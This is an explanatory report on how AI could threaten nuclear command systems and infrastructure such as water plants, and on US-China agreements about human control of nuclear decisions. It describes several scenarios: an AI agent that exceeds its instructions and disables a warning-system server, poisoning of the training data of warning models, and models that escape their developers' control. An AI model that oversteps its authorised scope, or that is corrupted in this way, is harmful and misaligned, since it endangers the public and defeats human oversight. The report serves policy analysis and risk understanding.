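# AI threats to nuclear command and critical infrastructure as a shared concern of the major powers

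## Nuclear command systems, industrial controls and the ways AI can threaten them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, finance and health care. Both depend on computers, and experts in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, worry that AI could disrupt either one.

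In September 2026, security experts from the United States and China described how an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the affected government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) traced the scenario to papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Sisson argued that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Neither government has publicly endorsed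 the two experts' proposals, though the dialogue helps inform official talks.

### From a missile warning to an order

Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American system, because other nuclear-armed states publish much less. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the term refers in China mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. Chinese and American delegations could therefore promise not to interfere with each other's NC3 but mean different things by the term.

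The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into five functions. John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, spells them out from American doctrine in an article for the Arms Control Association (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*):

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces and weapons.
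- Planning is the drafting and revision of plans for using them.
- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation that come before any use of nuclear weapons.
- Force direction is the carrying out of a decision, whether to launch, to stop or to disable a weapon.

Force management and planning go on for years in peacetime, while monitoring, decision-making and force direction can all happen within half an hour. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) expect the functions to blur together in a crisis, as people with little time try to reconcile conflicting reports.

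An intercontinental missile can reach its target less than thirty minutes after leaving its silo. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars detect it later, as it coasts through the middle of its flight. Computers combine these reports with intelligence and show the event on automated displays, and operators confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, then judges how likely it is that North America is under attack.

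At this stage the Pentagon looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, because they are unlikely to give the same false alarm at the same time. Sunlight may cause a false reading in an infrared sensor, for example, and a software fault may cause one in a radar.

The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers may make recommendations, but only the president can authorise nuclear use. If the president does, a command post sends an Emergency Action Message, the coded order that crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines act on. The message can travel by phone line, undersea cable, relay aircraft or satellite.

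The time leaders have left to decide depends on the plan. Under launch-on-warning, where a state fires before the incoming warheads land, Shanahan says they have "mere minutes". In other crises they may have days or weeks. The extreme haste in the September scenario is therefore limited to particular postures and moments, and a state that is confident its forces would survive a first strike can wait.

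American planners hold the nuclear command system to an "always/never" requirement. An order from the president must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one. The two demands conflict, because a network that passes orders easily under attack may also pass a false order easily. An intruder could undermine either demand, by blocking a real order or by faking the information that prompts one.

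Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in the US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, added piece by piece since the 1950s, and Shanahan reports that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems. Some of the equipment is very old, which limits how attackers can get in, but the Pentagon is moving its communications towards internet-like networks. Parts of the system also serve conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement, and some parts are commercial. Jiang (2026) warns that a cyberattack on satellites or their ground stations could compromise nuclear command, and that satellite internet services such as Starlink have blurred the line between space security and cybersecurity.

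### The computers that run a water plant

Power and water systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. An error in OT can move something heavy, hot or poisonous, rather than just spoiling a document or exposing a secret as an error in an office computer would.

A water treatment plant draws water from a river, adds a chemical that makes the dirt clump together, filters it, doses it with chlorine and pumps it to storage tanks. Each stage has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches and regulates machinery. The controller at the chlorine stage reads a sensor, compares the reading with the level engineers have set, and adjusts the dosing pump to correct any difference. It repeats this cycle for years, typically many times a second. Operators watch the readings on a screen in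 a control room and can change the target level from there.

Owners of this equipment struggle to install patches, the software fixes that close known security holes. A controller that holds a chlorine dose steady cannot restart to install a patch unless somebody takes over its job, so the owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Manufacturers build controllers to last for decades and often stop issuing patches long before the hardware wears out. When a patch does exist, engineers have to test it first, because even a small change in timing can upset the physical process. Many older controllers also carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it. Their designers assumed that only people inside the plant could send commands. An ordinary patch does not help much with this, because the controller is working as designed.

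Divided ownership also makes water systems harder to protect. Since 2018, the head of US Strategic Command has been responsible for the whole NC3 enterprise. No one has that role in the water sector, where thousands of separate utilities run their own plants, many without a single security specialist.

Breaking into a water company's computers is not enough by itself to poison a town. The office network and the controllers are often separate. An intruder who reaches a controller still needs to understand the process behind it, and the plant has mechanical limits, laboratory tests and staff who can turn valves by hand. News reports of "attacks on infrastructure" frequently conflate gaining access, taking control and causing harm.

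### Four dangers that go by one name

The phrase "AI threat to nuclear command" covers at least four situations, which differ in who is at fault and in what would help.

One threat is that AI built into a state's own NC3 makes an error with no enemy involved. It may report a launch that never happened, or miss one that did. Su and colleagues argue that such errors would be hard to rule out beforehand. There have been very few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data to train a model on. Many models are also opaque, so an officer with only minutes to decide could not find out why the alarm had sounded. People under stress also tend to over-trust machines, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

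There is also a good case that AI could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI might also recognise a failing sensor, and technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But if a good filter made false alarms rarer, officers could become readier to believe the few that got through.

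Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reported that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems, a broader category than NC3.

People can also use AI to attack, choosing the target themselves while AI makes the work faster, cheaper or possible for someone less skilled. Cortino and Murphy describe AI-enabled cyberattacks that harass parts of an NC3 system. The system's owner could interpret these as an attempt to disable it, and might blame the wrong attacker. Shanahan adds the threat of forged audio or video of a leader, released during a crisis. Attackers other than governments could also use AI this way, including against non-nuclear targets such as water plants.

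Sisson raised a different danger, that an AI agent might go beyond its instructions. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. For example, an intelligence service might tell an agent to map a rival's network, and the agent, in pursuing that task, might disable a server that turns out to belong to a warning system. Nobody would have ordered the damage, and the service might learn of it after the victim does. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what advanced AI agents do will be far harder than directing them towards a task.

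Finally, an adversary can corrupt the AI that a defender relies on. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists data poisoning, or tampering with a model's training data, among the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The symptoms look like ordinary error, so a defender who finds the model misjudging radar tracks has to work out whether it is simply unreliable or has been sabotaged. Poisoning could also undo the protection the Pentagon seeks by insisting on two independent sensors. If a single model merges the infrared and radar data before anyone sees them, one corruption can affect both. A water company that uses AI to detect intruders on its network faces a smaller version of the same risk.

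These situations can overlap. An outsider who hijacks a government's AI agent has both corrupted an AI system and used it to attack, and the victim will probably blame the government that owns the agent. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Testing helps prevent unintentional errors but does little about a hostile government. Deterrence may restrain a hostile government, but not an agent that attacks without instructions.

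### What a promise of human control covers

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses this principle alongside a broader Chinese statement of September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Of the five functions, the 2024 principle applies to decision-making and to the moment when force direction begins, so it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

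The promise therefore covers only the last step of one danger, error in a state's own NC3. It does not cover situation monitoring. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, stresses this gap between a pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons and the use of AI elsewhere in NC3. If a model misreads radar data and a president in full control orders a strike based on that reading, both governments have still kept the promise. Shanahan's concern is with an earlier stage, the use of AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, where leaders may not know that it has shaped the information they receive.

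Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who speak of keeping a "human in the loop" presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of American missiles to be false. Petrov was on duty at the warning system itself, whereas a president on a conference call hears a summary and has much less information with which to question the warning.

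The promise to keep launch decisions in human hands does not address the other three dangers. Even if only people can authorize a launch, a human can order an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, an AI agent can stray into a command network, and an adversary can poison a warning model. The promise is still worth having, because a machine with launch authority could turn any of these failures directly into a nuclear strike, with no one in Petrov's position to intervene.

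### Stability, attribution and confidence-building

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Su and colleagues' wider definition also requires that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. The narrower definition matters more for an incident that unfolds in minutes, because a government that thinks it is about to lose the ability to command its weapons has a reason to use them early, even if nobody intended that loss.

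Much then depends on attribution, which means working out who carried out a cyber operation and on whose orders. Investigators trace the machines first, then the people behind them, then the chain of command above those people, and each step tends to be slower and less certain than the one before. Jiang reports a belief among Chinese strategists that this uncertainty leads to miscalculation and escalation during crises. When an AI agent is involved, investigators must also establish whether it did what its operators told it to do. The best evidence of that is in the operators' own records, which the victim cannot see. The accused government, which the victim has the least reason to believe, may be the only party able to show that the event was an accident.

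Confidence-building measures are meant to ease that problem. They are voluntary, usually non-binding steps between rivals that make conduct clearer or communication easier, so that accidents are less often mistaken for attacks. An example is the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.

Arms control, by contrast, limits the forces that states may hold or deploy, and usually includes a way to verify that they comply. One example was New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Lonergan points out that the new channel and its accompanying talks would not restrain AI development on either side or change the balance between them, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification. Verification would be hard to add because a government can copy a model in secret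 and change its instructions in an afternoon, whereas inspectors can count missiles in silos. A confidence-building measure avoids that difficulty by requiring less, but it does not oblige either government to answer a call or to tell the truth when it does.

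## What governments have said and agreed

Official statements are a good place to look for fears that governments share, but some are stronger evidence than others. A sentence that two presidents approve jointly is strong evidence because both have accepted the same words. Separate government accounts of a meeting are weaker because they may differ, often on points the negotiators left unsettled. A minister's televised description of an agreement is weaker still because it comes from only one side.

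### Pledges about nuclear launch, 2021 to 2024

China set out its position on military AI in December 2021, in a paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, its diplomats warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", weaken trust between states, escalate conflicts and upset the strategic balance. They also asked governments, especially the major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage, a request that applied most obviously to the United States. The passage on risk mentions no particular weapon or computer system, so it could be a warning about NC3, but it fits drones and missile defences equally well.

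In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated this commitment that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. Britain's Ministry of Defence separately promised that people would keep political control of the country's nuclear weapons whatever AI its strategic systems contained.

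The word "informing" broadens the 2022 pledge. A warning satellite informs a president's decision, and so does the software that merges its reports with radar data. On a strict reading, the three governments promised human involvement in situation monitoring as well as in the final order. But "involvement" is a loose word. An officer who glances at a screen and passes on a machine's conclusion is involved, and the three governments set no standard for how carefully the officer must check that conclusion.

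American diplomats then tried to get other states to adopt the pledge. They put it in the February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI that was open to other states, but the version that governments endorsed that November left it out. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the same month for their governments' first formal talks on AI. They issued no joint statement, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

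China accepted a version of the pledge six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included the point in its own account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. No later text on AI and nuclear weapons has had such clear backing from both governments.

The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it omits the work of informing the decision, which includes the warning systems. It also does not specify what human control requires, so a president who had thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy it.

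In December 2024 the US Congress backed the American side of the promise with a statute. A clause in the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A new president can ignore a predecessor's summit statement more easily than a statute. However, the clause carries no penalty, and it too concentrates on nuclear use.

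### Nuclear-armed states at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The non-binding resolution called on states with nuclear weapons to keep command systems that contain AI under human control and oversight. Well over a hundred governments voted for it, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT did. The United States and Russia were among the very few that voted against it, and China abstained.

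These votes are poor evidence that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had promised human control in 2022, and China had accepted it for the launch decision in 2024. The resolution went further than the Lima sentence because it covered whole command systems. It also came from a body in which states without nuclear weapons hold most of the votes, and nuclear-armed governments rarely welcome its advice on how to run their forces.

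The Trump administration objected more broadly to UN work on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. Chinese officials support global governance of AI. On 23 October 2026 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A bilateral channel suits both governments for now, because Washington can treat it as an alternative to global rules and Beijing can treat it as a step towards them.

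Russia has been the most reluctant of the five. When Dean appealed to it in 2024, it had made no pledge like the American, British and French one. That December, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a wider General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Russian diplomats have argued in UN talks on autonomous weapons that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to maintain human control. A government can hold that view and still keep people in charge of its missiles, but its rivals then have no written commitment to cite.

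The NPT review conference in spring 2026 offered another chance, but it ended without consensus, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The failure is little evidence of disagreement over AI, because the final document needs every delegation's assent and an objection on any subject can block the whole text. The outcome still left the treaty's members without a common text in which to record a principle of human control. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so even a successful conference would have left out four nuclear-armed states.

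### The Washington agreements of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that the White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Neither is what nuclear planners mean by strategic stability, so its use in later US-Chinese texts is not evidence that the two governments have agreed on anything about their nuclear forces.

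The AI agreement grew out of trade diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September. Lonergan recounts that at the meeting American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during that month's round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The 2024 Geneva meeting, held under Biden, had taken place outside that mechanism.

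The visit ended with a list of eight outcomes, which China published in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh covers the channel for AI incidents and the AI Dialogue, in which officials are to exchange views on risks and benefits. The other items include tariffs, Iran, narcotics and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran, and the AI item does not repeat the Lima sentence.

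In its own fact sheet, published late on 25 September, the White House called the technology "super intelligence" or SI, the name Trump prefers, and reported that the Chinese side had agreed to the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

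Economic officials have represented the dialogue in public ever since. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. A treasury and a commerce ministry can exchange information on testing commercial models, but they do not run missile warning or military cyber units. They would need to include the people who do before they could discuss an intrusion into a command network.

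Below its eight outcomes, Xinhua added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may give officers a forum of their own. The item does not mention AI, but the memorandum could matter more than the AI Dialogue in an NC3 incident, since officers would be among the first to see the damage. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

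The US and Chinese governments left the hard questions for a November session. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators explained that time had been very short in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account expected the two sides to work on a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and giving more countries a voice. Its examples of serious incidents were models that escape or go out of control, and it also raised concerns about deepfakes that damage social trust. It did not mention nuclear command. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that California might move faster than Washington and build trust that could later spread.

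It is unclear whether the November session took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the session was still due and that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel. An opinion article published a week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note that the next dialogue would be held in November. By then Trump and Xi had met again, in Shenzhen.

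### Two versions of the 2026 agreements

The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Reuters reported the interview, and the Singaporean site AsiaOne republished the report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, which came from the state news agency Xinhua and was republished in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention any agreement on military AI.

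The table shows the two governments' wording side by side. The September entries come from the White House fact sheet and the Chinese list, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and from the Chinese account of the September summit that Lonergan cites.

| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
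| Status of the talks (September) | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next session (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (September) | Absent from the passage on the dialogue and channel | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Human control (November) | People take part in any military decision that AI makes; AI has no autonomy in major military actions (AsiaOne) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong) |
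| Form of the November statement | Television interview with the treasury secretary | State news agency's summary of Xi's remarks |

The two governments' September versions describe the same dialogue and the same channel, and their differences are small enough that an official on either side could work from both. The Chinese text uses the ordinary word for AI, although the White House reported an agreed term. In the Shenzhen account, "super intelligence" appears only where Xinhua is summarising Trump.

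The November versions differ more. Xinhua reported that Xi raised AI, saying the two countries "should" coordinate to guard against its security risks and keep it under human control. The only agreement it reported was to map out an action plan for their relationship. Bessent, by contrast, described a joint decision about military operations. Xi may have assented and Chinese officials preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. Until Beijing confirms the American version, other governments should treat it as one participant's report.

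Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that people must be involved before any "major military operation" is launched. A rule about any military decision would cover a program that chooses which enemy server to disable, but a rule about major operations might not, because the military could class the intrusion as minor, or as intelligence work rather than a military operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the pledge would work.

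In a third account of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an item on a financial news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of the Bessent interview, and it fits poorly with the reluctance Trump expressed in September to add new guardrails.

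The Chinese formula is broader than Bessent's but less precise. Taken literally, a promise that AI always remains under human control covers civilian models, intelligence agencies and any AI agent that exceeds its instructions. But Xi did not say who must exercise that control or what would break the promise. The American formula is easier to apply, at least to major military operations.

Russia joined the other two governments in Shenzhen on the same day. In a declaration of four short points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, Xi, Putin and Trump reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, cyberattacks or command systems. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reported that they set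 no timetable for the talks and made no new arms control agreement. The declaration gives Russia a place in a forum where the three could discuss AI in NC3. It would also have been a natural place for Russia to accept the Lima principle, but the leaders left it out.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected tariffs to be the unfinished business there.

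### The motives each side gives

Officials in both countries speak of misunderstanding. China's 2021 paper listed miscalculation first among the dangers. On 10 November 2026, Bessent told a New York association on relations with China that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Before the September summit, he had described the aim as a move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. Much of this could reflect a fear for nuclear command, but it would apply equally to a runaway trading program or a faulty commercial model.

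Misuse is the other common theme, though the two governments may have different culprits in mind. In September the Chinese side wrote that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but did not say who might abuse it. Rivals can easily accept such wording because each can assume it refers to criminals, terrorists or the other party. After Shenzhen, Bessent told an interviewer that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In the Reuters report he did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering those attacks. Even so, concern about misuse can lead a government to seek both cooperation with China and a larger lead over it.

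China has a motive for controlling AI that the United States lacks. Lonergan points out that Chinese leaders see AI as a security risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. Chinese officials may therefore treat a model that spreads forged videos or organises dissent as a security incident, while American officials may treat it as a dispute over content. When Chinese officials ask for AI to remain under human control, they may partly mean state control. The two governments could then agree on the phrase but disagree about how it applies to a particular case.

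Competition limits how far either side will go. "Whoever wins AI wins", Trump said before the September summit, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Trump said in September that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The military pledge, which promises that a person will take part in launching an operation, does not slow the development of AI models, and Bessent saw no conflict between it and the race for supremacy.

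Chinese officials suspect that safety can serve as an excuse for holding their country back. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that create barriers to other countries' AI development. After Reuters first reported in July 2026 that AI talks were planned, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted tighter American controls (Asia Times, 2026). The November chip rules probably looked to them like confirmation. The objection has some force, because a government that helps to define a dangerous model can define it to include its rival's products, and pre-release testing could require Chinese firms to reveal how their models work. It applies much less to a promise about nuclear launch, which takes nothing from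 Chinese industry. That may be one reason Beijing accepted human control over nuclear use while it was still protesting against the chip controls.

### Firm words on launch, few on cyberattack

Official texts give good evidence that Washington and Beijing both reject letting a machine decide on nuclear use. Two American administrations and the Chinese leadership have endorsed human control in some form, and Britain and France took the same position in 2022. There is much less evidence that Washington and Beijing share a fear that an AI-assisted cyberattack, or a stray AI agent, could cripple a command network. The experts who described that danger in September 2026 were not speaking for their governments. None of the agreements from Lima to Shenzhen includes a promise not to interfere with a rival's nuclear command, control and communications, and none mentions power grids or water systems.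 UN members have endorsed voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure, but those norms were not written with AI in mind.

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to addressing the danger. It could carry a warning that an American or Chinese agent had entered the wrong network, but it is unclear whether the governments intend to use it that way. Bessent spoke only of "serious incidents", and a Chinese commentator thought first of models that escape their developers. Officials may also have private reasons for keeping the definition open, since an explicit rule for reporting intrusions into NC3 would raise the question of why either side's software was there.

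Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker faces no penalty for making it, whether or not it is true. The Lima promise comes close to this, because neither government can inspect the other's command system, and a state that was secretly automating its launch decisions could have agreed to the same words. Cheap talk can still be informative when both speakers want the same outcome, as two drivers do when they signal which way they will swerve. Few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war, and each benefits if the other also leaves that decision to humans. This shared interest makes the promise believable, but it also makes the promise weak evidence of restraint, because both governments would probably have behaved the same way without it.

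Governments would give up more by promising to limit cyber operations than by promising human control. Intelligence services value access to a rival's networks, and armed forces may want the option of disrupting its communications in a war. A government that gave this up would also have to trust that its rival had done the same. The two governments' interests diverge on this point, and their official texts do not address it. The omission does not prove that either is preparing to attack nuclear command, but it fits a pattern in which governments promise most readily what they already intended to do. China took more than two years to accept a narrower version of the Western pledge of 2022, and all five recognised nuclear powers declined to support the UN resolution, which suggests that even promises about human control carry some political disadvantage. A published rule barring each side's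 cyber forces from targeting NC3 would carry a greater one, and would be better evidence that the fear is strong enough to change what governments do.

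## Why an AI cyber incident could push rivals towards war

The United States and China have not promised to keep their hackers out of each other's nuclear command systems. Strategists have argued for years that such an intrusion could start a war that neither side wants. They call this inadvertent escalation. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who has developed much of the theory, uses the term for escalation that results from operations or threats that nobody meant to be escalatory (*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, 2020).

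Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies also produced the main joint account by American and Chinese experts, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). It drew on meetings that began in 2017, and the two teams checked the English and Chinese texts word by word. The experts used only public sources and did not speak for their governments, though they first confirmed that both governments would welcome the project. Their agreement is good evidence that well-connected people on each side find the same chain of events plausible, but little evidence of how likely it is, because they worked from imagined scenarios. They also wrote before AI agents were common, and treated AI mainly as a new source of faults in warning and command systems.

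### Spying and preparing an attack look alike

A state can build and test a missile on its own territory, but it has to prepare a serious cyberattack inside the rival's network, often months or years ahead, because the attack must fit the particular machines it will disrupt. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers first had to carry out long reconnaissance in Iranian networks, and the program could not have attacked North Korean centrifuges. Gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime, so that a state can disrupt it later, is called pre-positioning.

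A spy needs the same access as a saboteur. Perkovich and colleagues quote a veteran operator as saying, "When you are in, you are in." Defenders who find foreign software in a command network may need a long time to work out what it does. Acton points out that even if they establish that it only copies files, the intruder could send something destructive through the same gap. The intruder cannot easily reassure them. Admitting to the intrusion would help the victim close the gap, and a promise to go no further is hard to believe when the intruder can change plans without any visible sign.

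Governments have defensive reasons to break into a rival's NC3. A government that can see its rival is not preparing a launch has less cause for alarm, so espionage may even calm a crisis, as long as the victim does not discover it. A state that finds an intruder in its command network knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it rarely knows whether its camouflage has fooled a spy satellite.

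Defenders search harder for intrusions once a crisis begins, so they may find old ones when tensions are already high. Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why leaders might then respond with force. Leaders may fear going to war with a sabotaged network. They already think badly of the rival because of whatever caused the crisis, and the surprise may make them angry. The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present when leaders decide. Senior officials can also misjudge the scale of cyber operations. For example, Robert Work, as deputy secretary of defense, described some fairly modest ones against Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs".

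There is considerable evidence against this part of the theory. Researchers have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, and American survey respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Leaders can ignore an intrusion that the public never hears about. But none of this evidence comes from a recent military crisis between great powers, and Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that they could not dismiss the danger.

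Leaders may also have stayed calm because cyberattacks have so far been weak. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) says this is because attackers struggle to predict effects, work under complicated secrecy rules and have trouble assembling enough experts. AI agents could ease at least the shortage of experts, which would make past restraint a poorer guide to the future.

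### When one network serves two kinds of war

Where nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, an attacker may hit nuclear command while trying to avoid it. In the United States, some communication and early-warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China may run its nuclear and conventional missiles through one command system. The Pentagon has also been linking the sensors and communications of all its services under a programme called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. According to Perkovich and colleagues, American officials expected the programme to be "intertwined" with NC3.

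Suppose American and Chinese forces are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan, and Chinese hackers disable a satellite ground station to stop American ships from receiving targeting data. If the station also carries missile warnings, American commanders lose part of their view of China's nuclear forces. They may conclude that China disabled the station to prepare for a nuclear strike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning". It could happen even to a government that does not fear losing its whole arsenal. As of Acton's 2020 article, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

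The hackers in this example might not know what they had hit. Governments keep the layout of NC3 highly secret, and Perkovich and colleagues think attackers are therefore very likely to affect systems without knowing their nuclear role. Cyber operators and nuclear planners within one government also work in separate, closed communities and seldom share what they know. An AI agent would have the same incomplete information, and might move through a network faster than its supervisors could check where it had gone.

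The Russian experts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov also warned, in *Entanglement*, that even a local war could turn nuclear in this way, and that officials underrate the risk because they expect any escalation to be deliberate. Entanglement can also protect a system, since an attacker who knows that a satellite carries nuclear warnings has a strong reason to leave it alone. But secrecy often prevents attackers from knowing what a satellite does.

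### Acting before the means are gone

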